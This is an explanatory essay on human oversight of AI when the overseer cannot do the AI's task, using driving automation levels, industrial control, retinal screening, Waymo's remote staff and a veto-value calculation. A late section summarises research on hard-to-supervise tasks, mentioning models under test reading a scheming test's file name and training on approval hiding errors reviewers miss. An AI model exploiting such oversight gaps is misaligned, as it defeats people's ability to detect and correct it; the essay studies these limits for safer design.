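# Human fallback in AI oversight when the overseer cannot do the AI's task

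## What Level 2 driving automation assumes about the driver

Human fallback means that a machine does a task while a person stands by to step in if it fails or does the wrong thing. In Level 2 driving automation, for example, a car steers itself along a motorway while someone in the driver's seat watches the road. This can work because the person knows how to drive, so they can tell good driving from bad and take over if the system fails.

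In many arrangements for overseeing artificial intelligence, an AI system drafts or decides something, and a person, the overseer, watches its work and intervenes when necessary. People find the overseer's presence reassuring, as they do a driver's in a car, because they believe the overseer could spot a mistake and correct it. The competent human fallback assumption is the premise that the person overseeing a system can do its task well enough to judge it and take over. This premise holds so often for cars that people rarely state it. But AI systems now write proofs, software, diagnoses and research that their overseers could not have produced and often cannot assess. Knowing exactly what the designers of a Level 2 car count on helps show what is missing in these cases.

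### The driving task and the levels of automation

The term "Level 2" comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September and replaced one from April 2021. Its one-line descriptions of the levels are plainer, and it now describes Level 2 as support for both steering and speed, with a driver who supervises continually and steps in when needed. SAE International warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which divide the work of driving between driver and system more exactly.

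In the April 2021 edition of its driving automation levels, SAE International divides the work between driver and system using the dynamic driving task, meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to whatever is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing a destination or route. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of the things that happen on a road. The driver still has to watch the road and respond, so SAE counts the driver as still driving.

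Fallback is the response when the automation fails or leaves the conditions its maker built it for, such as clear weather or a certain kind of road. Depending on the level of automation, a person or the system either continues driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, SAE's term for a stable, stopped state.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
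| Watching the road and responding | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person in the seat, after an alert or an obvious fault | System |
| What the person in the seat is | A driver who supervises constantly | A "fallback-ready user" who need not supervise | A passenger |

A Level 3 feature might drive through a traffic jam until it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It then alerts the person in the seat, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and hands over. A driverless Level 4 car with a serious fault has no one to take over, so it switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. SAE International explained the difference between waiting for an alert and supervising by comparing the alert to a fire alarm, which people can hear without having watched for a fire. A Level 3 user likewise only has to notice the alert, while a Level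 2 driver has to watch for the problem itself.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends each party to do. SAE International saw no practical way to determine the level by testing the car. The level also does not depend on how people behave. "Driver" in J3016 is a role, so someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

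### The Level 2 driver's duties, and where the licence comes from

In 2021 SAE International gave the Level 2 driver four continuous duties. The driver does whatever part of the driving task the system does not do, supervises the system and steps in as necessary, decides when to switch it on or off, and immediately performs the whole driving task whenever that is required or the driver wants to. SAE defines "supervise" as monitoring the feature, responding when it acts inappropriately, and completing the rest of the driving. Its example is a driver who brakes after noticing that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a bend.

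These duties do not include holding a driving licence. The closest wording is in Level 3, where the fallback-ready user must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". The document defines a driver only as a user who performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. This fits its purpose, since SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal and sets no requirements through them. It also cautions that words such as "driver" and "operate" may mean something else in law.

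J3016 leaves the driver's competence, on which Level 2 depends, to traffic law. Almost everywhere, a person needs a licence to drive on public roads, and to get one must ordinarily pass a test of the rules and a practical test in which they drive the car themselves. This requirement still applies when a Level 2 feature is on, because the person remains the driver. Licensing is far older than driving automation, and its tests do not show whether the skill of driving carries over to supervising.

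Beyond requiring a driving licence, the law often adds little specific to Level 2. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that many American state laws on autonomous vehicles cover Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. In practice, he adds, people often presume that the human supervisor is responsible for a crash even if the automation was steering. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to label an advanced system Level 2, because the label keeps the system outside those laws and makes the driver likely to be blamed for a crash.

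### Driving and fallback are different abilities

In a note to its definition of fallback, SAE International says that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that being capable of one "does not necessarily entail the ability to perform the other". The note was already in the 2016 edition. SAE's example is a Level 3 system, which can do all of the driving in the conditions its maker chose for it but may not always be able to get itself to safety when something breaks. It may manage this only when there is an empty shoulder beside the road.

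The point holds for people too, although SAE International did not develop it that way. Some driverless vehicles have no controls that an occupant could drive with, but they may still have an emergency stop lever. A passenger who doesn't know how to drive can pull the lever, and the system then stops the vehicle.

Some driving tasks are also beyond a competent, licensed driver. SAE International described a Level 4 feature that drives in a high-speed convoy with very small gaps between vehicles. If the person on board asks to take the wheel, the system may first move the car out of the convoy, because people may be unable to drive safely that close together. This design turns the task back into one a human can do before handing it over.

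### Noticing, judging, stopping and taking over

Since a person can have some of these abilities without the others, human fallback is easier to examine as four functions. Noticing is becoming aware that something may be wrong. Judging is working out whether the system's action is wrong. Stopping is blocking or halting the action, and taking over is doing the task in the system's place. SAE's term "supervise" covers several of these functions, which causes no problem in a car, where one person can usually perform them all.

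Even in a car, an intervention need not use all four. SAE International's examples of Level 2 include a parking feature that the driver operates from outside, by holding down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog gets in the way, the driver has to see it and realise that the car should not continue, but can stop the car by releasing the button, without touching the steering wheel.

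A licensed driver on a motorway is plausibly competent at each function. They notice trouble because they know how a car normally moves and feels. In one of SAE's cases, a faulty brake pulls the car slightly to the left, and the driver sees it leaving its lane and corrects it. They can judge the system's actions because they perform the same few actions themselves, so they need only ask whether they would drive this close or this fast. Stopping the system is easy because a Level 2 system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. Taking over is ordinary driving, which is what the licensing test checked.

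Even so, a driver cannot catch every failure. Koopman gives the example of a feature that depends on visible lane markings. An experienced driver can see that the paint is worn, but cannot know how worn it must be before the camera loses it. Koopman also describes failures, such as a sudden swerve, that an ordinary driver cannot correct in time. He classes these as design defects, for which nobody should blame the supervisor. A system that relies on a supervisor should not require more than a supervisor can do, and this principle is useful well outside driving.

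### Why competence does not ensure attention

A Level 2 system need not warn the driver of a problem, so the driver has to notice it, which takes attention as well as skill. Part of Koopman's argument is that the driver may not have enough time to respond. At best, a person begins to respond a fraction of a second after a hazard becomes visible, but it can take tens of seconds to think through a complicated situation, or for a driver whose mind has wandered to grasp what is going on. A drive can go from normal to fatal in well under half a minute.

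The other part of the argument is that good automation makes it harder to stay attentive. Koopman notes that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to concentrate on dull monitoring work. He asks readers to imagine a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one, or will switch the feature off. If the car has stopped correctly 999 times in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake at the thousandth sign. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is familiar. Each success makes watching seem less necessary, so drivers are least prepared for the most surprising failures.

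The driver in this story would still stop at the sign in an ordinary car, so Koopman's remedies are aimed at attention. He wants cameras that follow the driver's eyes, alerts when the driver looks away for too long, and a car that moves more cautiously and eventually stops if the driver does not respond. He considers simply telling people to pay attention inadequate. The equipment does not check whether the person can drive, and does not need to, because the licensing authority has already done so.

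### A motorway and a tax return

Suppose the owner of a small pottery in Ireland sells online to households across the European Union and keeps some stock in a German warehouse for faster delivery there. She uses an AI agent to prepare her value added tax return. Once her cross-border sales to EU consumers pass €10,000 a year, the tax on them is due in the customer's country, and she can report them all in a single return at home. But a pot sent from the German warehouse to a German customer is a domestic German sale, which belongs in a separate German return. The agent puts these sales in the single return anyway. It applies the correct German rate, and the totals match her books, but the filing is wrong.

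A motorway driver whose car starts to drift towards the next lane sees it within a second or so. The owner can notice some faults just as readily, such as a total that disagrees with her bank statement or a country missing from the list. Nothing comparable alerts her to the warehouse error, and she may first learn of it from a letter from a German tax office years later. She can notice errors only when they involve something she already knows.

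Something may make the owner uneasy about the German sales. A driver in that position can compare the car's behaviour with their own driving, but she has never prepared one of these returns, so she has nothing to compare the agent's work with. She knows best where the stock sits and what she sold, and can check that the agent has those facts right. But she cannot judge the rule that turns them into an entry on a form, and the agent got that rule wrong. On Koopman's principle, the fault would lie with a product that left such an error for her to catch.

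The owner can stop the agent as well as any driver can stop a car. As long as the agent cannot submit the return by itself, she only has to withhold her approval, which takes no knowledge of tax. But the deadline will then pass, and a late return can bring penalties. Taking over is harder for her than for the driver, who can grip the wheel and carry on to the next exit. She would have to learn a good deal of European tax law before the deadline or pay an accountant, who would then be the competent human in the arrangement.

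The owner has days to review the draft, while the driver has only seconds to react. But she could read it closely all week and still approve it when she shouldn't. The driver's weak point is attention, which engineers can at least measure and prompt. The owner may be fully attentive and still not know enough to tell when to reject the draft, and a camera tracking her eyes would not detect that problem. How much protection can an overseer in that position provide, and what could substitute for the judgement she lacks?

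## Taking over, stopping and other ways to intervene

The pottery owner could not take over from her agent, but she could still have stopped it, undone some of its work or passed the tax return to an accountant. A better-designed agent might also have had its own fallback, such as refusing to file when a sale did not fit its rules. All of these require less of her than taking over would, but each can fail.

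### What each option asks of the overseer

Halting the AI is the least demanding intervention for the overseer, who needs a working control, the authority to use it and a rough idea of what will happen next. People easily overlook this last requirement, because halting a machine usually feels like a return to normal. Halting fails when the halted state is itself harmful, or when outside events continue, such as the approach of a filing deadline.

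Undoing means returning to an earlier state. Engineers can make this possible with one button if someone has saved that state, but the button can't take back a sent email or a dose of medicine. Undoing also becomes more disruptive over time, because other people build on the work. If a bookkeeping agent miscodes one supplier in March and the owner restores the February accounts in June, she also loses three months of correct entries. Removing only the wrong entries requires someone who can tell which ones they are.

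An overseer who lacks the skill to handle a case can hand it to a specialist. They have to recognise that the case is beyond them, know whom to ask and describe the problem. General practitioners do this daily when they refer patients whose conditions they cannot treat. Referral fails when no specialist is free in time or when the case gets lost.

A fallback run by the system requires nothing from the overseer during a failure. It relies instead on designers having foreseen the failure and worked out a safe response, and it works only if the system's sensors or checks detect the failure.

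### A migration halted halfway

People who lack the skill to do the AI's task will choose halting more than any other intervention, but it is not always safe. In an invented example, a tool-hire firm has 40,000 customers and a website that takes orders around the clock. An AI agent is moving customers' delivery addresses from the main customer table in the firm's database to a new table that allows several addresses per customer. It works in batches of 1,000, copying each batch to the new table, checking the copy and then deleting the originals. It will switch the website to the new table after the fortieth batch. Halting it partway would leave the website using the old table, with some customers' addresses missing.

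The firm's manager, who cannot read database code, is watching the agent's log. After the seventeenth batch, she notices that the agent has been deleting customer data. She presses stop, and the agent halts at once.

At this point 17,000 addresses exist only in the new table and 23,000 only in the old one. The website still reads the old table, so it finds no address for 17,000 customers, and their orders reach the warehouse with blank labels. The agent had made no mistake. The database worked before the migration and would have worked after it, but the manager has left it partly migrated, and it does not work in that state.

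Her other options are now harder to use than they were an hour ago. She could let the agent continue, if she trusts it again. She could restore that morning's backup, which would bring back every address and erase the 60 orders that have come in since. A database engineer could copy the 17,000 addresses back in minutes, if she can reach one on a Saturday evening. In the meantime she can take the website offline. That costs the firm sales, but it prevents more bad orders and requires no knowledge of databases.

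An engineer could have planned the same migration so that the manager could stop it safely. The agent would copy all the addresses and leave the originals alone, while the website saved any new address to both tables. The agent would then switch the website to the new table, and delete the originals only after a week without trouble. Whenever the manager pressed stop, the website would have a complete set of addresses to read.

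### What makes a stop safe

The second plan works because it meets three conditions that the first does not. There must be a known safe state, in which people can leave the work without further harm, and the system must be able to reach it from any point. In the first plan, the only such states were the beginning and the end. The steps taken so far must also be reversible, or at least harmless if nobody completes them, which is why the deletion belongs last. Finally, the halted work must be able to wait until someone competent arrives, which the manager's work could not do because the website was still taking orders.

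Any one of the three can be missing while the other two are present. A surgical robot that halts mid-operation may have done nothing irreversible, but the patient cannot wait long. An agent that has sent 17,000 of 40,000 mistaken emails can stop safely at any moment, and should, but nobody can unsend the emails that have already gone out.

Even for cars, the safe state depends on the surroundings. SAE's minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, is usually a stop at the roadside. Koopman points out in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that waiting in a breakdown lane is not necessarily very safe. Stopping in lane on a fast motorway could kill someone, but Koopman accepts that a car might stop in its lane in a slow traffic jam, as long as it does not do so too often.

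An overseer who cannot do the task also cannot check these conditions at the moment of stopping the system, so someone competent has to arrange them when planning the work. Otherwise, the overseer's power to stop the system may offer no protection.

### Moving the fallback from the person to the system

Level 3 driving automation falls between relying on the driver as the fallback and relying on the system, since the person in the seat may stop watching the road but still has to take over. Koopman considers this weak even with licensed drivers. The warning may last only a few seconds, and the car may give none for a fault that is supposed to be evident. A fault that is evident to an engineer may not be evident to an ordinary motorist, particularly one who is watching a film because the car is supposed to be driving itself. One regulation for automated driving in traffic jams gave people ten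 seconds to respond, which Koopman thought too short for complicated situations at higher speeds.

A driver can make some use of a ten-second warning before taking over, but an overseer who cannot do the AI's task needs enough warning to fetch someone who can.

Koopman then imagines a Level 3 car without this weakness. It asks the driver to take over, but if nobody responds, it reaches a minimal risk condition anyway, whatever has gone wrong. He argues that such a car is by definition a Level 4 system, because it doesn't need the driver to respond and its request is only a convenience. A Level 4 car need not be a good one, since the definition also allows a car that pulls over every kilometre and waits for someone to drive it back up to speed.

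If an AI system depends on its overseer taking over to stay safe, the overseer has to be able to do the task. If the overseer cannot do it, the system has to reach a safe state unaided, and the designer has to show that it does. An agent that often stops and asks for help can meet this standard even if it is mediocre at its task.

Designers in some fields made the second choice long ago. In the three cases below, nobody on the spot can take over, and something else provides the fallback.

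### Aircraft that nobody can fly by hand

Some military aircraft are designed to be unstable because this makes them more agile. Without constant correction, the nose swings up or down faster than a pilot can react. The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, needed its flight computers to adjust the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. The pilot steered with the stick while the computers kept the aircraft stable, which no human could do, however skilled.

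The X-29 could not stop safely in mid-air either, so its engineers made other computers the fallback. The aircraft carried three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if a second failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system.

Spare computers protect against breakdowns, but much less against a design mistake they all share. In August 1993 a Saab Gripen, a fighter that also depends on its computers, went out of control during a display over Stockholm. The computers had not broken down, but their control program responded badly to the pilot's large, rapid stick movements. The pilot survived by using the only fallback left, which was to eject, and the aircraft crashed on an island in the city without killing anyone.

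### An eye test with no eye specialist in the room

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no eye specialist reads them. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) reports that if the system finds more than mild disease, it advises referral to an eye care professional. Otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months.

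The FDA based its decision partly on a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Existing clinic staff ran the system after about four hours' training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, more detailed images of the same people's eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the independent grading limits how much this could have affected the results.

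Both sets of results were usable for 819 people. The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Both beat the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. Earlier studies had measured eye doctors who examined patients directly against the same grading scale, and found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

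The 65 people whom the system wrongly flagged would go to a specialist, who can recognise the mistake. The 25 whom it wrongly cleared would go home, and nobody able to spot the error would examine their eyes for a year. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and the system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. The same design would suit a fast-moving disease badly.

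For another 33 people, the system stopped without giving a result and reported that the images were not good enough. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic should treat a missing result as a reason to refer the patient, not as an all-clear. The system tests for only one disease. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of them might have had some form of it. A specialist examining the eye might have noticed the enlarged cup, but the clinic staff had no way to.

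When an AI system screens for diabetic retinopathy, the human fallback is a referral to an eye specialist, which works only if the patient goes. In a trial among young people with diabetes, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, the system flagged 25 participants, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care professional within six months. Only 22% of the control group did, but they had no positive result to prompt them. In a Rwandan trial described in the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 51.5% of referred patients who got the AI system's result immediately attended their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The immediate result helped, but about half the patients who received it still did not see a specialist.

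*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by the physician Roxanne Tyroch (2026), reprints the American Medical Association's policies on AI. With few exceptions, they call for a "qualified human" in medical decisions, defined as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. This requirement makes the competent human fallback assumption part of policy. In retinal screening, however, patients reach such a physician only after a referral.

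The same policies say that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, states in a brochure that it accepts liability for the performance of its algorithms. The clinic remains responsible for using the system properly. By contrast, people tend to blame the driver of a Level 2 car even when the car was steering. The courts have not settled who is liable for autonomous clinical systems. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) expected judges and juries to favour physicians who follow a rigorously validated system, but wrote that real clarity would come only with lawsuits. Abràmoff also co-wrote that article.

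### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so the car must perform the fallback itself. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, *Fortune*, 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, TechSpot, 2026).

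Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so results from old miles may not apply to today's car. Problems on one kind of road can also be missed in the totals. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of its miles probably come from ordinary streets.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company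 had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But it had already paused freeway rides that year after similar incidents in May, and its fixes had not kept the cars out of construction zones.

A car that drives into a closed lane has presumably not detected a problem, so its fallback never starts. Here the police and the regulator noticed the problem and stopped a whole category of trips instead of a single car. That stop met all three conditions for safety: the cars could keep working on city streets, the state can lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault, and nobody has to hurry. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so those cars have a competent driver again.

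### What Waymo's remote staff can and cannot do

Companies that run driverless vehicles still employ remote staff, and in February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them what those staff do. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff can advise its driverless lorries but cannot drive them. Waymo gave much the same answer. Its staff do not watch the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends them a question, and someone answers within seconds, perhaps by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the advice. If it loses the connection, it looks for a place to pull over. About 70 people were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which would be far too few to supervise each car as a driver supervises a Level 2 car.

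The closest Waymo's staff can come to taking over is using a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained staff member can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Otherwise, taking over requires a person at the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting to move it. With Waymo's help, the officer needed nearly a minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a nearby garage.

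Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together.

The staff's advice can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The bus was flashing red lights and had its stop arms out, but an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. No crash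 followed. Markey's office noted that every company had claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Waymo says that the car is always in charge of driving. Koopman had already replied, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that this does not rule out a person doing part of the driving. In Austin the agent had no steering wheel or brake, but the car had stopped where it should, and the agent's one-word answer set it moving again.

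## Judging an action without the skill to perform it

Almost any driver could have told the Waymo in Austin that it was looking at a school bus with its signals on, but the agent in Michigan still answered wrongly. Many overseers face harder questions. People can judge some things they cannot make, as when a diner who can't cook tastes that the soup is too salty. The pottery owner had no such way to detect the misplaced German sales. How much an unskilled overseer can protect anyone depends on how often the AI's mistakes are ones a person can notice without being able to do the task.

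### What a weaker monitor can check

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined this problem in industrial plants where a computer controlled temperatures and flows while an operator watched, ready to call a supervisor or take over. To judge the computer, the operator has to know what the plant should be doing. That can be hard in a batch process, which makes one quantity of a product at a time, because the temperature may have to rise, hold and fall on a schedule, so the correct reading changes over time. Special training can teach the schedule, or a screen can display the target values. But Bainbridge pointed out that a computer able to work out the targets could also compare the readings with them, and the operator would still have no way to tell whether the computer was working properly.

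A more serious problem arises when the computer is better at the job than the operator. It decides faster than a person can, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the company chose a computer on the grounds that human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which decisions to accept.

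A club player watching a strong chess program is in a similar position. The player can see whether a move is legal, who has more pieces and, eventually, who won. If the program gives up its queen, the player may not know for several moves whether the sacrifice was brilliant or a malfunction. General judgement of this kind catches gross failures and bad outcomes, but often late.

Bainbridge warned that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, for example, the computer may keep opening a valve to maintain the flow, and the readings will look normal until the valve is fully open. She wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

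She advised that when a person must check the details, the computer should use only methods and criteria that the operator can follow, and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would work better. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins. Following this advice means giving up some of the performance that justified using the computer.

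Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed, and many overseers of AI have more time than a plant operator. They can ask the AI to explain itself or do the work again. Extra time helps a reviewer who could eventually work out the right answer, though doing so may not be worth the time.

### The reviewer's dilemma

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, consider police forces that use AI and promise that a human will review its output. They think this works tolerably well for narrow AI, which is built for one task. Suppose a face-matching program identifies two photographs as probably showing the same man. Testers have measured how often the program is wrong, and the officer contributes other information, such as the fact that the man was in hospital that evening, rather than repeating the match.

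General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can attempt any written task, changes the reviewer's job. It might read a case file and write the assessment an analyst would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in the assessment, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. According to Relins and Birks, a reviewer who can do this makes the system redundant, and one who cannot has to redo the work to verify it. They conclude that an organisation can have the full time savings or meaningful human review, but not both.

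Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

The claim about redundancy is too strong as a general rule. Radiologists can read mammograms (breast X-rays) without help, yet many do better with an AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 participants, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44%. The AI directed their attention and let them spend less time on easy cases, but it did not replace their skill.

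Relins and Birks could reply that reading mammograms is a narrow task, which their argument exempts. The other trials in Sánchez's review partly support them. In one, researchers gave 50 physicians written case descriptions and asked them to reason towards a diagnosis. Access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, helped very little: physicians with it had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

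Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how hard it is to check the AI's output. A radiologist can look at a spot that an AI system marks on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. This explanation fits the dilemma well, but the trial did not test it. The physicians may also have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

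### When checking is easier than solving

For some tasks, verifying an answer takes much less work than producing it, contrary to what the other half of the dilemma assumes. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The checker needs only a calculator and doesn't have to know how anyone found the factors. Similarly, a computer program can check a formal proof line by line with much less work than it takes to find the proof.

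Some answers are only partly easy to check. If an AI system plans a route for a delivery van with 80 stops, the driver can quickly confirm that the route includes every address and fits into a working day, but confirming that no shorter route exists is far harder. An unskilled overseer can therefore often establish that a plan is acceptable, but not that it is the best available. An acceptable plan is probably enough for a delivery round.

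A written summary is harder to judge. Imagine that a detective receives a two-page AI summary of 60 witness statements, in which every sentence cites a page. She can look up each citation in a few minutes and find that all of them are accurate. But if the summary omits a witness who contradicted the rest, she would find this out only by reading the statements, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Relins and Birks make the general point that a text can mislead without saying anything false if the writer leaves out evidence or gives it the wrong weight. Automated reviewers also have trouble with omissions. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

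Even an automatic check covers only what its designer thought to test. Relins and Birks cite an experiment in which AI-written programs often passed the automatic tests but were still unfit for use. A program can return the right results and still be impossible for another engineer to maintain.

The dilemma therefore holds for some work but not all, and a single document can contain both kinds. If the pottery owner concentrates on the totals because she can check them, she may feel she has reviewed the whole return.

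### Hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe more precisely where checking fails. They discuss alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

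An overseer can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can say whether there is a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". An organisation can compensate for random mistakes by asking several reviewers and taking the majority view, but if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, adding more of them increases confidence without improving accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although the evidence did not support it.

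Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. In most fields, evidence eventually exposes bad judgements in this way. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment research it could come too late. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after the system is released.

Humans make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those of AI systems would be worse. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might design a test to find out whether a model is scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that the model under test can read. Agents can also produce so much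 work that reviewers have to hurry. In future, agents' arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

Their remaining reason is that errors can occur together. Suppose ten studies each find that a system is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten studies are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a one in five chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five. These figures are invented, but the danger is real when copies of one model have done all the studies. A reviewer could examine each study, find no fault in it and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

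Bowkis and colleagues support these reasons mostly with argument rather than measurement, and some of the reasons could also support the opposite conclusion. For example, an AI system's mistakes may be strange, but a reviewer who learns to recognise them could find them easier to spot than a colleague's. The effect of training on approval has the best experimental support.

### What a veto is worth

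An overseer with imperfect judgement may still be worth having, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose the overseer can reject any action before it takes effect, and a share *e* of the AI's actions are wrong. The overseer rejects a share *h* of the wrong actions (the hit rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). Each wrong action that gets through causes a loss *L*, and each right action rejected causes a loss *C*, perhaps through delay or repeated work.

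Without an overseer, the average loss per action is *e·L*. With one, the wrong actions that slip through cost *e·(1 − h)·L*, and the mistaken rejections cost *(1 − e)·f·C*. The overseer therefore reduces the total, before anyone counts the cost of the overseer's time, only if

*e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·C*

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, with *f* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *C* = 5. In 1,000 actions, an overseer who catches a fifth of the errors would block 4 of the 20 wrong actions and 98 of the 980 right ones. This prevents an average loss of 0.40 per action but causes a loss of 0.49, so the veto does more harm than good. An overseer who catches four-fifths of the errors prevents a loss of 1.60 and causes the same 0.49. With these numbers, the overseer has to catch just under a quarter of the errors to break even.

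If a wrong action costs 1,000 instead of 100, even the weaker overseer saves 4.00 at a cost of 0.49. This is a fair argument for keeping an unskilled person in charge of a dangerous system, provided that rejecting an action is cheap and safe, which it was not for the tool-hire firm's database. Improving the AI weakens the case for an overseer. In the original example, the stronger overseer costs more than they save if the AI makes fewer than about 6 mistakes in 1,000 actions.

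When *h* equals *f*, the veto carries no information. If the overseer rejects a tenth of the wrong actions and a tenth of the right ones, 2% of the rejected actions are wrong, the same share as among all actions. Rejecting a tenth of the actions at random would work as well. If such a veto still appears worthwhile because errors do so much harm, rejecting every action would be better, and the operator should switch the system off.

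The calculation treats every error as equally harmful, although an unskilled overseer probably catches mainly the crude ones. If these are also the less harmful ones, the hit rate exaggerates how much harm the veto prevents. The calculation also requires values for *h* and *f*, which few organisations measure.

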